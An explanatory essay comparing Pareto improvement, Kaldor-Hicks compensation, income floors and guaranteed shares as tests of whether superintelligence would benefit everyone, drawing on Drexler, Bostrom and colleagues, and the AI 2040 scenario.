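# Should superintelligence leave everyone better off? Pareto improvement and guaranteed shares as tests of the outcome

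## What it means to leave everyone better off

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability in general, not only in a single task such as chess. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that it could bring revolutionary technological and economic advances across many sectors, far faster than anything in recent history. In the scenario they examine, cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and the economy grows several orders of magnitude faster than it does now.

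A world with superintelligence could be extremely rich, but its wealth might go to very few people. Wages have always been spread more evenly than income from capital, and machines that replace workers would move income from wages to capital. Whoever builds the first superintelligent system might gain a lead that nobody can close. A government with automated police and surveillance would also depend less on public support. Bostrom and colleagues argue that extreme concentration of wealth is more likely in this transition than in ordinary times, though they do not claim it will happen. They also argue that fairness requires sharing the benefits with everyone who bears the risk. Building superintelligence may endanger everyone alive, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it.

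The companies building AI often promise that everyone will benefit. Meta, for example, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that "the abundance of the future can be shared by everyone". That could describe a world in which each person holds an equal portion, or one in which most people gain a little and a handful gain nearly everything. Some writers would accept either world, as long as each person gains. Others want each person to hold a fixed fraction of the resources. Still others would send most resources wherever they do the most good and reserve a small part for humans.

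### How much there is to divide

Most of the resources at stake lie far from Earth. Self-replicating probes could in principle travel to other galaxies and build there, but because the universe is expanding, even light sent today would never reach places beyond a certain distance. The reachable resources, which many writers call the cosmic endowment, are the matter and energy that probes from Earth could reach before expansion puts them out of range.

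Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that light sent out now could reach at most 16.5 billion light years, a sphere containing about 20 billion galaxies (rounded up from 17.5 billion because the density of galaxies is uncertain) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. This is an upper limit, since probes would travel slower than light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or some 20 million. The estimate also depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

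Other estimates are lower. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that a civilisation could colonise about 4 billion galaxies. Arbital's short reference entry *Cosmic endowment* gives about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, and Bostrom and colleagues give 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰.

These differences hardly matter for the question of distribution. If 20 billion galaxies were divided equally among the roughly eight billion people now alive, each person would receive two and a half. Even the lowest count of stars would give each person more than a hundred million. But reaching half of the galaxies would take about 30 billion years even at the speed of light, so a claim on them means little to anyone who doesn't expect to live enormously long and doesn't care what happens after their death.

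### The tests

For a long time, economists followed Jeremy Bentham and compared whole societies by adding up well-being. The total-value view generalises this approach, holding that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being or value, regardless of who gets it. Sen (1999) points out an awkward consequence in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. If a disability keeps someone from getting much enjoyment out of income, the utilitarian ideal would give that person less income than others, because the same money would add more to the total elsewhere.

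In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded many economists that no scientific method can compare one person's well-being with another's. Without such comparisons, economists cannot add up well-being across people and look for the outcome with the highest total. They turned to a criterion that needs only each person's own ranking of the alternatives. A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes at least one person better off and no one worse off than in a stated *baseline* situation. The choice of baseline matters because the same outcome can be a Pareto improvement over one baseline and not over another.

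Under the standard definition in economics, a change is a Pareto improvement even if only one person gains and the other eight billion stay exactly where they were. Sen puts this definition in a footnote and gives a more demanding one in his main text, which requires everyone's utility to rise. A promise to leave everyone better off is therefore a promise of more than a Pareto improvement in the standard sense.

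In another respect the definition is very strict, since a change fails it by leaving even one person worse off. It is hard to think of any large change that harms nobody. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, therefore uses a looser version in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where he argues that the prospect of vast growth could give rivals a reason to cooperate. He looks for futures in which almost everyone is better off than they are now, and almost no one is worse off. This is an *approximate Pareto improvement*, though Drexler doesn't put a number on "almost".

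*Pareto efficiency* is easy to confuse with Pareto improvement. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Efficiency therefore depends on what else people could have had, not on what they had before.

Most real policies have losers, so the Pareto principle usually gives no ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* observes. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way round this. Kaldor's case was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. The *Kaldor-Hicks test* counts a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should receive anything was "a political question" on which an economist as such had little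 to say.

That gap between "could" and "do" has drawn most of the criticism. If the winners compensate the losers, everyone gains or breaks even, and the ordinary Pareto test would have approved the change anyway. If they keep the money, the losers are worse off, even though they could have been compensated. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes a second, more technical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change brings more of one good and less of another, the test can approve both the change and its reversal. The contradiction disappears if there is only one good, or if relative prices stay the same. Superintelligence would presumably shift relative prices much more than the repeal of the Corn Laws did, which is a reason not to rely on this test to judge the far future.

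The last two tests concern what each person holds, regardless of what anyone held before. A *guaranteed share* is a fixed fraction of total resources that a person will get whatever happens to the rest. A *floor* is a fixed absolute amount, which does not grow with the total. The floor fits well with the sufficiency view in philosophy, which Harry Frankfurt defended in 1987 and which gives priority only to people below some threshold.

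A guaranteed share of the economy can end up paying far more than a fixed income floor, even if both start at the same amount. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of it could pay every human being $40,000 a year. They calculate that the world economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or double about six times, to reach that size. At that point, a floor of $40,000 and an equal share of the 5% would pay the same. If the economy then doubled again with the population unchanged, the share would pay $80,000, while the floor would still pay $40,000 and take up only 2.5% of the economy. After ten more doublings, the share would pay over $80 million a year and the floor would still pay $40,000.

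### Three people with ten each

A small example shows how the tests relate. Three people each have 10 units of the only resource, written (10, 10, 10), and each is better off with more of it. There are four possible futures, and the share test requires each person to hold at least 20% of the total.

| Outcome | Total | Pareto improvement? | Passes Kaldor-Hicks? | At least 20% each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
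| (100, 100, 5) | 205 | No | Yes | No (smallest share 2.4%) |
| (40, 40, 40) | 120 | Yes | Yes | Yes (33.3%) |
| (150, 11, 11) | 172 | Yes | Yes | No (6.4%) |
| (9, 9, 9) | 27 | No | No | Yes (33.3%) |

Someone who just adds up resources prefers (100, 100, 5). The third person has lost 5, half of what he had, but the other two have gained 180 between them. They could compensate him many times over, so the outcome passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If each of them actually gives him 3 units, the result is (97, 97, 11), which has the same total and is a Pareto improvement. It still fails the share test, because 11 is about 5% of 205.

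In this example, a change from (10, 10, 10) passes the Kaldor-Hicks test exactly when it raises total resources, because with a single good the winners can compensate the losers only if they gain more than the losers lose. The total-value view, however, sums well-being, which need not rise in proportion to resources. If each doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount to their well-being, (40, 40, 40) has the highest sum of the four and (100, 100, 5) drops to second. A believer in total value therefore cannot choose between these two without a theory of how much additional resources improve people's well-being.

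The Pareto test and the share test are independent, so a future can pass both, only one, or neither. The outcome (150, 11, 11) is a Pareto improvement but fails the share test. The outcome (9, 9, 9) passes the share test but fails the Pareto test, because all three people have become poorer. The outcome (40, 40, 40) passes both tests, and (100, 100, 5) fails both.

With enough growth, any division that meets the share test also leaves nobody worse off. If three people start with 10 each, this happens once the total reaches 50, because a fifth of 50 is 10. Unequal starting points raise the threshold. A person who began with 25 of the original 30 is sure to be no worse off only when the total reaches 125, so if growth is modest, a rule that enriches almost everyone can still leave today's richest people with less. However much the total grows, a division can pass the Pareto test and fail the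 share test. With a total of 30,000, the division (29,978, 11, 11) is still a Pareto improvement over 10 each, but two of the three people hold less than 0.04% each.

If superintelligence does bring enormous growth, the dispute is less about (9, 9, 9) than about (150, 11, 11). *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes such a future, in which a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, might let even the poor live like kings while a few immortal trillionaires control most of the cosmic endowment forever. If everyone does live better than before, this future passes the Pareto test. It may also meet any floor that people today would think to ask for, but it fails the guaranteed-share test unless the required share is very small.

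### Many ways for everyone to gain

The Pareto test does not rank (40, 40, 40) against (150, 11, 11). Both improve on (10, 10, 10), and a move from either to the other makes somebody worse off. The same is true of most pairs of improvements on the same baseline. The test also constrains a smaller share of the total as the total grows. Keeping three people at 10 each takes 30 units, which is a quarter of a total of 120, and any division of the remaining 90 passes the test. If the total grows from 30 to 30,000, those 30 units are only 0.1% of it, and the test leaves the division of the other 99.9% open.

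A Pareto efficient outcome does not necessarily leave everyone better off. Suppose three people start with 10 units each, and the most they could have in total is 205 units, divided in any way. The outcome (205, 0, 0) is Pareto efficient, because the other two can gain only if the first person gives something up. But it is not a Pareto improvement on (10, 10, 10), because those two have lost everything. The outcome (40, 40, 40) is a Pareto improvement, but it is inefficient because it leaves 85 units unproduced.

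The test works differently as a constraint than as a goal. As a constraint, it rules out some futures, and another criterion is needed to choose among the rest. Of the four futures, it rules out (100, 100, 5) and (9, 9, 9). Someone who then wants the largest total picks (150, 11, 11), and someone who wants at least 20% for each person picks (40, 40, 40). In its strict form, the constraint gives every person a veto. If the winners in (100, 100, 5) could not or would not compensate the loser, applying it would mean giving up a total gain of 175 units to prevent a loss of 5. Bostrom and colleagues avoid so strict a rule. They treat "universal benefit", some share of the gains for everybody exposed to the risk, as one desirable feature to be weighed against others.

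The test is too easy to meet as a goal. Moving from (10, 10, 10) to (11, 10, 10) is a Pareto improvement, so anyone who aimed at nothing more could stop there, even with 120 units within reach. One could keep making Pareto improvements until none remain, but the result depends on the starting point. Suppose the first step goes from (10, 10, 10) to (150, 11, 11), which becomes the new baseline. No later Pareto improvement can then lead to (40, 40, 40), because the first person would lose 110 units.

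A first step of this kind could last for a very long time if it involves property rights over galaxies. In July 2026, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to a scenario in which today's distribution of wealth carries over into permanent ownership of cosmic resources. Even the poorest people in that scenario are rich by 2026 standards. The post's author places the scenario at around the 95th to 99th percentile of expected outcomes, from worst to best, and would be grateful for it as a whole, but still refuses to accept the permanent inequality as a default.

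## The case that abundance lets everyone gain

Enough growth makes it possible for everyone to gain, but a powerful country or company might still prefer to fight for nearly all of the new wealth. Eric Drexler argues that if resources are about to grow enormously, each rival does better by settling for a reasonable share than by trying to take everything.

Drexler (2018) presented the idea in a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in London and used the name "Paretotopia" for outcomes in which all parties make very large gains. He presented it again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), and several of his later essays on military competition over AI rely on it.

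### Why growth could make rivals share

Drexler starts with two parties, A and B, who divide a fixed total of 1. If each holds 0.5, one can gain only what the other loses. He then lets the total grow, first by 50% and then a thousandfold. To compare the results, he uses *logarithmic utility*, the assumption that each doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount to their well-being. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much well-being as going from $100 million to $200 million.

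After 50% growth the total is 1.5, and an equal division gives each party 0.75. But if A takes 90%, B keeps only 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. Drexler thinks both sides would still have strong reasons to fight at this level of growth. After thousandfold growth, an equal division gives each party 500. If A takes 90%, B still has 100, which is 200 times its original holding. Once the total has grown at least fivefold, the 90–10 division is a Pareto improvement, because B's tenth is then at least the 0.5 it started with.

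A would still rather have 900 than 500, but Drexler answers that "greed brings risk". Trying to take almost everything provokes opposition and may fail, whereas other parties are likely to support a division that looks fair to them. He concludes that, given this risk, a party loses on average by trying to grab everything and does best to aim for something the others would consider reasonably fair.

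Drexler makes this argument with diagrams and doesn't say how likely a grab must be to succeed before it is worth trying, but his assumptions are enough to work that out for a simple case. A starts with half of the total, and its gain is measured in doublings of that starting amount. After 50% growth, an equal division is worth 0.58 doublings to A, and 90% of the total is worth 1.43. If a failed grab leaves A with what it started with, its gain is zero. A grab that succeeds with probability *p* is then worth 1.43*p* on average, so it beats sharing only if *p* is above 0.58/1.43, or about 0.41. After thousandfold growth, sharing is worth 9.97 doublings and 90% of the total is worth 10.81, so *p* has to be above 0.92.

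| | After 50% growth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| Each party's half | 0.75 | 500 |
| What A gets from a successful grab | 1.35 | 900 |
| A's gain from sharing, in doublings | 0.58 | 9.97 |
| A's gain from a successful grab, in doublings | 1.43 | 10.81 |
| Chance of success needed if failure leaves A with 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Chance of success needed if failure leaves A with 10% of the new total | 0.73 | 0.73 |

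Under logarithmic utility, abundance doesn't reduce the value of the extra resources. Going from half of the total to 90% is worth 0.85 doublings in both columns. But abundance increases how much A stands to lose. If a grab fails, A loses the doublings it could have had by sharing, which are 0.58 after 50% growth and nearly ten after thousandfold growth.

### Losing might not be so bad

The threshold of 0.92 therefore depends on A losing all of the growth if it fails. That might be true of a devastating war, but it's less plausible for a lost lawsuit or a bloodless struggle for control of a government, after which the loser still lives in a much richer world.

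Suppose instead that a failed grab leaves A with 10% of the new total and B with the rest. After thousandfold growth, A would then have 100 units even if its grab failed. The grab is worth trying if its probability of success is above about 0.73, and this threshold is the same after thousandfold growth, 50% growth or no growth at all. The size of the total cancels out because every outcome is a fraction of it, so the threshold is always log(0.5/0.1) divided by log(0.9/0.1).

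So growth alone doesn't remove the incentive to grab, and it might even make a grab safer. A winner who could keep all 1,000 units gives up only 0.15 doublings by leaving the loser 100, and a rival who expects this generosity has less to fear from losing.

In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler replies to part of this by arguing that the value people put on an outcome depends on the position from which they view it. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year. Under logarithmic utility, this person should care as much about getting $200 million rather than $100 million as about getting $200,000 rather than $100,000. Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the choice between the smaller sums, because either of the larger ones would be a life-changing windfall from where they stand now.

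This seems psychologically right, and it makes 900 less attractive relative to 500. But for someone who starts with 0.5, getting 100 after a failed grab would also be a life-changing windfall. If all three amounts seem much the same, a successful grab gains little and a failed one loses little. The reply is stronger if people still see a real difference between 100 and 500 but hardly any between 500 and 900. For example, a utility function of −1/*x* levels off much faster than the logarithm and raises the threshold from 0.73 to 0.90, though the threshold still doesn't depend on the amount of growth.

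Abundance alone gives A no reason to hold back, but a small risk of war restores much of the argument, because A then has more to lose as growth increases. Suppose a grab would get A its 90% with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave it with 10%, so that the grab beats sharing. Now add some chance that the dispute turns into a war that wipes out the growth and puts A back at 0.5. After 50% growth, A should still try the grab unless the chance of such a war is above 27%. After thousandfold growth, a chance of just over 2% is enough to make sharing the better choice.

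### One large step or many small ones

In the same footnote, Drexler writes that his argument requires decision-makers to face what is in effect a single decision about a very large expansion, rather than a series of small decisions.

Seventeen successive rounds of 50% growth multiply the total by almost a thousand. If the parties treat each round as a separate contest, and a failed grab returns the loser to where it stood at the start of that round, a grab needs only a 0.41 chance of success each time. The parties would never face the choice for which the threshold is 0.92.

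At the 3.5% a year that Drexler gives as typical of the world economy, a thousandfold expansion would take about 200 years, much longer than any negotiator plans for. His argument needs AI to compress that growth into a period that people do plan for, and they have to believe beforehand that it will. Not everyone expects such rapid growth. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) disputes the common claim that automating AI research would bring molecular nanotechnology and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun within a few years. It urges people who expect this to think harder about what it takes to build such things.

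### People who cannot fight back

In the example, A shares because B might resist. If B can't resist, A's chance of success is close to 1 and the thresholds don't protect B. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, one assumption behind Drexler's kind of future is that power remains spread widely enough to stop any single actor from imposing an outcome. The survey also warns that if the powerful use a head start to lock in their advantages, growth for everyone won't help those who start behind.

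Assuming only two parties also makes the argument look stronger than it is. With ten equal parties, a fair share is 10% rather than 50%, so a party has much more to gain by taking 90%. If failure leaves that party where it started, the threshold after thousandfold growth falls from 0.92 with two parties to 0.76 with ten and 0.61 with a hundred. One party among a hundred would normally find it harder to overpower the rest, but a company or government that controlled the first superintelligent system might not.

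Most of the eight billion people alive today control neither an army nor an AI company. If they gain, it will probably be because the powerful can help them while giving up so little. In a cheerful example from Drexler's talk, the billionaires "remain on top, and build starships", while the global poor remain at the bottom and "only have orbital spacecraft". Everyone is richer but keeps the same rank, which makes this future easier for today's elites to accept. But the risk of conflict gives the billionaires no reason to hand out the spacecraft, so they would have to want to, or political institutions would have to make them.

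*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic commentary on the blog Strange Cities, lists economic concentration among the important questions that Drexler says little about. He writes mostly about how rival powers can avoid fighting, so the gap matters less for his purposes than for a test of whether each person ends up better off.

Drexler also limits his claims about individuals. His "(almost) everyone" allows for some people to lose. In another footnote, he says he expects any future with such powerful technology to deeply disrupt human affairs, and he doesn't try to show that people would prefer that future, taken as a whole, to the present. He calls the question moot in practice because the prospect of expanded resources would change people's incentives either way. That position is reasonable for someone trying to prevent a war, but it means his argument shows at most that nearly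 everyone could have more resources. A person could have far more resources and still lose things that mattered more to them.

### Wants that growth does not satisfy

Logarithmic utility never levels off completely, but some wants can be fully satisfied. Someone who wants a comfortable house and good medical care may have little use for a second galaxy. Drexler counts such wants in favour of his argument, because people who have what they want gain less by fighting for more. He also expects a growing part of the economy to consist of non-rivalrous goods, such as software, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else.

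Abundance is less able to satisfy people's desire for status. A *positional good* is something people value for how it ranks against what others have, and growth can't give everyone a higher rank. In the extreme case where A and B care only about who has more, a thousandfold expansion leaves them as opposed as before. A 90–10 division would then make B worse off even though B had become 200 times richer. Drexler acknowledges that concern for relative status limits how far goals can align. He thinks vast growth would help "to some degree", since large differences in wealth can coexist with high living standards for all. How much it helps depends on how much of people's well-being comes from rank.

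Some actors might value every additional unit of resources as much as the last, such as a person who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings, or an AI system with an equally open-ended goal. If A is one of these actors and failure leaves it where it started, the threshold after thousandfold growth is only 0.56, and further growth would not raise it above that. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* treats unbounded desires, for resources or for status, as cases in which abundance no longer reduces conflict.

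The same survey raises the problem of things that nobody can divide or multiply, such as a holy site that two groups both claim. The standard solution is a lottery, though the survey notes that nobody has explained how to enforce one. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) similarly concedes, with some irony, that an analysis based on material welfare may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil.

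Drexler worries most about the desire for power over others. In the 2018 talk he suggests that we object to others having great resources and security mainly because they tend to use them at our expense. If so, B could be 200 times richer and still have good reason to fear A. Drexler says the value people place on such power "remains problematic", and he connects it to the question of how unequal parties could be secure against each other.

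### Security between unequal powers

States often arm out of fear. When one country builds weapons to defend itself, its neighbour may mistake this for preparation for an attack and build more weapons too, which is known as the security dilemma. Abundance could make this worse by letting both countries buy more weapons.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) proposes defensive stability as a solution, in which neither side could successfully attack the other even if one had much greater resources. He argues that advanced AI could design and build defensive systems on a massive scale. Countries could agree to build far more defensive systems than offensive ones and verify that they had done so. Each side would also let the other check what its weapons could do, without revealing everything about them. Drexler doesn't assume that defence is inherently easier than attack.

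In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives each of two great powers a choice between cooperation and domination. If both cooperate, each gets +95. If only one seeks domination, it gets +100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces an uncertain result, which he writes as "±100?". The gap between 95 and 100 is small because of the argument about abundance. With so little to gain, a power that risked a loss of 100 by abandoning cooperation would need a 97.5% chance of victory just to break even.

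Yet under Drexler's payoffs, each side does better by seeking domination, whatever the other does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if its rival cooperates, and some chance of winning instead of a certain loss if its rival seeks domination. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would still be better off if both cooperated. Abundance has reduced the gain from seeking domination against a cooperative rival to five points, but it hasn't reduced the fear of receiving −100.

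Drexler writes that states would choose cooperation if they had "mutual confidence", and he asks for confidence-building measures to create it. Reliable defences would do more to encourage cooperation, because a country could no longer win 100 by betraying a cooperative rival. So in this version of the argument, cooperation depends mostly on defence and verification, and abundance makes it easier to achieve.

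It is an open question whether such defences are possible. Drexler is very optimistic, and he offers as a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and stops anyone from making a pandemic organism. He grants that this level of intervention suggests dystopian possibilities. A system that could protect everybody from attack would also be very dangerous if one group controlled it, which brings back the worry about power over others.

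Drexler has a stronger case that racing for dominance is dangerous. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he points out that countries don't know what their rivals' AI can do, how quickly it will improve or what their rivals have stolen from them. If one side became sure it was about to win, the other might see a threat to its existence and strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. This risk makes sharing attractive after thousandfold growth, when a roughly 2% chance of disaster could cancel the benefit of trying to seize a larger share. The argument is strongest for two nuclear powers that both expect AI to make them enormously richer.

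### Preparing the agreement in advance

None of this affects anyone's behaviour unless they believe the growth is coming. In 2018, Drexler thought serious policy discussion had no room for the possibilities he was describing. He told his audience that the technologies policymakers found credible and those he considered realistic were "disjoint sets".

He therefore suggested starting with milder versions that officials could discuss without embarrassment, such as very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the whole solar system, or widespread automation instead of superintelligent services. Researchers and former officials from rival countries could meet unofficially, in what diplomats call track-two talks, and draft agreements for a future that their governments didn't yet expect. The drafts would be ready when policymakers got what Drexler calls a "hard shove from reality".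 He wanted these plans to appeal to groups as different as the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor.

*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* turns this into a strategy for changing course late. Governments keep competing for now, because Drexler considers it unrealistic to ask them to stop, while analysts study defensive systems and prepare contingency plans. As AI makes the military future harder to predict, governments lose confidence in their old strategies and adopt the contingency plans. AI then helps them negotiate the details and build the defences quickly. By 2025, Drexler had added pressure to the strategy. In *Coercive Cooperation*, the first country to see the benefits of a deal pushes its rival to accept it, mainly by warning about dangers that an arms race would create for both of them.

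*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes Drexler's approach as "strategic judo". He wants to change what powerful people see as their own interest, so that they push towards good outcomes without being asked to become more generous. The commentary describes this as promising but raises the questions of what concrete actions would bring a Paretotopian world closer and whether anyone can describe a realistic path to it.

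*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position just before abundance arrives, when AI is already powerful but the means of coordination are incomplete. Drexler's wish to preserve relative wealth could encourage such a scramble. If a deal will fix each party's share at what it holds on signing day, a party that first raises its share from 50% to 60% ends up with 20% more (about a quarter of a doubling), however large the total later becomes. The prospect of the deal therefore gives every party a reason to increase its share before signing. Agreeing on the shares early would remove that incentive, but early on few people believe there will be much to share.

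### A surplus that could satisfy everyone

The idea that abundance could reconcile rivals has since reached a larger audience. In *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduced a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to develop AI under joint controls. Alexander writes that if powerful AI is really close, "there's a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone".

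Alexander uses this mainly to win over people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He offers the economist Tyler Cowen triple-digit growth in the 2030s instead of double-digit growth, and the investor Marc Andreessen a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. He argues that a slower, safer path could still give them more than they had hoped for. Like Drexler, he wants a plan ready before governments need it. But he agrees with the economist Milton Friedman that real political change happens only in a crisis, while Drexler hopes governments will change course late but before a crisis.

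The post also gives a counterexample to the idea that growth alone would keep the peace. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If the two started out equal, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years and "could easily crush its rival". China would be in danger even though its economy had grown about a thousandfold, as in Drexler's example. The United States would hold about 90% of the combined total without having taken anything from anyone. Alexander thinks this could start a new arms race. In the scenario, the countries prevent it by restricting AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that they can all monitor.

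## The case for giving each person a fixed share

In Alexander's example of uneven growth, China is better off by the Pareto test, even though its share of the two countries' combined economy falls to roughly a tenth. People who favour a guaranteed share think this fall matters too. They apply the same reasoning to individuals, because someone can grow richer every year and still end up with a vanishingly small share of total wealth.

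### Keeping up with growth

A floor, such as the $40,000 a year in the example from Bostrom and colleagues, doesn't grow with the economy, so whoever sets one has to guess in advance how rich the world will become. Setting each person's share as a fraction avoids that guess.

A fixed share is worth less when the total shrinks. In 2017 the world economy produced about $81 trillion. Five per cent of that, divided among some 7.6 billion people, comes to about $530 each, so a share of this size would keep few people out of poverty if the growth never came or a war destroyed it. Promising everyone a floor or a share, whichever pays more, would solve this problem, but the floor may prove unaffordable. A floor of $40,000 for each of those 7.6 billion people would have cost $304 trillion, nearly four times everything the world produced. Shares alone don't carry this risk, as long as the fractions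 don't add up to more than the whole.

### Dividing what the Pareto test leaves open

If three people start with 10 units each and their total grows to 30,000, the Pareto test guarantees each person only their original 10 units, which allocates 30 units in all. Guaranteeing each person at least 20% of the total would allocate 18,000 units, and this share would stay at 60% however much more the total grew, while guaranteeing each person one third would allocate the whole total.

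A share rule's usefulness depends on the total size of the shares. If the shares of everyone alive add up to 5% of the economy, markets, elections or force will still determine who gets the other 95%. People's incomes would keep rising as the economy grows, but rivals would have nearly as much to fight over as under the Pareto test.

Giving each person an equal share would also weaken the motive for a last scramble for position. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* says that the team behind the Plan A scenario recognises this danger. A company can gain bargaining power by buying more chips, but that doesn't increase the number of its owners, so they would have little reason to scramble for whatever part of the total the rule covers.

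### Payment for a risk nobody chose

These advantages are practical, and someone who expected to win everything could dismiss them. If the argument from risk is right, the winners also owe everyone else something.

Bostrom and colleagues see "universal benefit" as compensation for the danger, owed to everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence and anyone else it could harm. They base this on a more general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging payment for people whom someone else's activities put at risk, even if the harm never happens. The principle matters most where victims couldn't be compensated afterwards, because they would be dead or the company responsible would be bankrupt. Nobody could pay or receive compensation after a disaster that killed everyone, so the money has to come from the futures that go well.

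In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow Plan A, the scenario his team wrote to reduce that danger. He compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", where one bullet in six chambers gives about a 17% chance of death, but he still considers every alternative worse.

It's less clear that a debt of this kind calls for a share. Compensation normally depends on the size of the risk, which doesn't grow when the profits do. If some fixed sum makes up for a 15% chance of dying, a floor at that level would settle the debt, however rich the company later became. The argument supports a share only if we think of people as partners in a venture. Partners often divide the profits in proportion to what they put in, and if each person has put in one life, that suggests equal shares.

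Bostrom and colleagues ask only for "some share" of the benefit and a "reasonable degree of compensation", and neither phrase fixes an amount. People's stakes aren't really equal either. A healthy child stands to lose eighty years of life, while a ninety-year-old may stand to lose two and could gain centuries if AI cures ageing in time.

The partnership comparison also fails because partners agree to join, and nobody asked the girl in Azerbaijan. But this difference seems to strengthen her claim. If the developers had needed her consent, she could have demanded part of the profits, not just the smallest sum that made the risk worth taking.

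Bostrom and colleagues caution that if companies have to pay for the risks they create but get no credit for the good they do to others, they will avoid many worthwhile experiments. An AI company could argue that the medicines it makes possible are enough compensation. They might be enough under the universal benefit requirement, provided they reach everyone.

### How much the powerful would have to give

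Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or where. Most people also value their first $100,000 far more than their hundredth $100,000. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that most of us would gain from agreeing now, as a kind of insurance, that the winners will share what they win.

They extend this to power, suggesting that most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although both options average one life. This is their case for guaranteeing each person some power, perhaps through inalienable rights.

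Insurance only appeals to people who don't know whether they will need it. The founder of a company with a commanding lead has little selfish reason to agree to fixed shares, and more people may be in that position as the outcome becomes clearer. This is another reason to agree on shares early.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that a small share could be enough. Some aims are *resource-satiable values*, meaning a small part of the available resources can satisfy them almost completely. They imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. It might then hardly matter whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. They call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity.

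They use meat to show how wealth makes a weak concern effective. A planner who cares mostly about what consumers want, and only slightly about animals, might allow factory farming in a poor country. As the country gets richer, cheap meat matters less, and eventually the planner would discourage factory farming. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never discourage it.

Epsilon-magnanimity requires very little of the powerful, which makes it easier to accept but also too weak to justify a large share for each person. Even the outcome (150, 11, 11) could satisfy it, if 11 units were enough for everything a person reasonably wants. Anyone who wants the other two to have more has to argue that more resources would keep improving their lives, or that the gap itself harms them, for instance by giving the first person power over them.

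### A dividend that follows computing power

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed scheme for sharing the gains. It presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%. In the scenario, people receive a cash dividend in the 2030s and, after superintelligence arrives in 2040, claims on resources in space.

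By the mid-2030s AI systems can do most office work. Only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox, so voters need another source of income and create a "citizen's dividend". Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the dividend follows the production of computing power because the prices of most other goods are falling extremely fast. It pays each person $25,000 a year when it begins in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the falling prices.

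That is a 64-fold increase, or one doubling every four months. A $25,000 floor set in 2033 and adjusted for prices in the same way would be worth less than 2% of the dividend two years later.

Governments pay for the dividend by limiting computing power and making companies trade permits for it. The limit exists mainly to keep the economy from more than doubling each year. It is hard to tell whether the dividend is a guaranteed share in the strict sense. If the limit applied throughout 2033–35, a fixed fraction of the economy could grow at most fourfold in those two years, but the dividend grows 64-fold. The dividend may take up a growing fraction of the economy, or the adjustment for falling prices may account for the difference. Either way, people's incomes rise with growth, but nothing here guarantees them a particular fraction of the economy.

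In the project's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, and the average person's real wealth grows by about as much. An average can rise 200-fold even if most people gain nothing, so the ordinary person's gain in this scenario depends on the dividend as well as the growth.

A person's share also depends on where they live. The plan begins as an agreement between the United States and China, and other countries receive access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of future AI wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. The universal benefit requirement gives the girl in Azerbaijan a claim to her part because she bore the risk, whereas in the scenario she receives it because the United States and China choose to be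 generous.

### Claims on the galaxies

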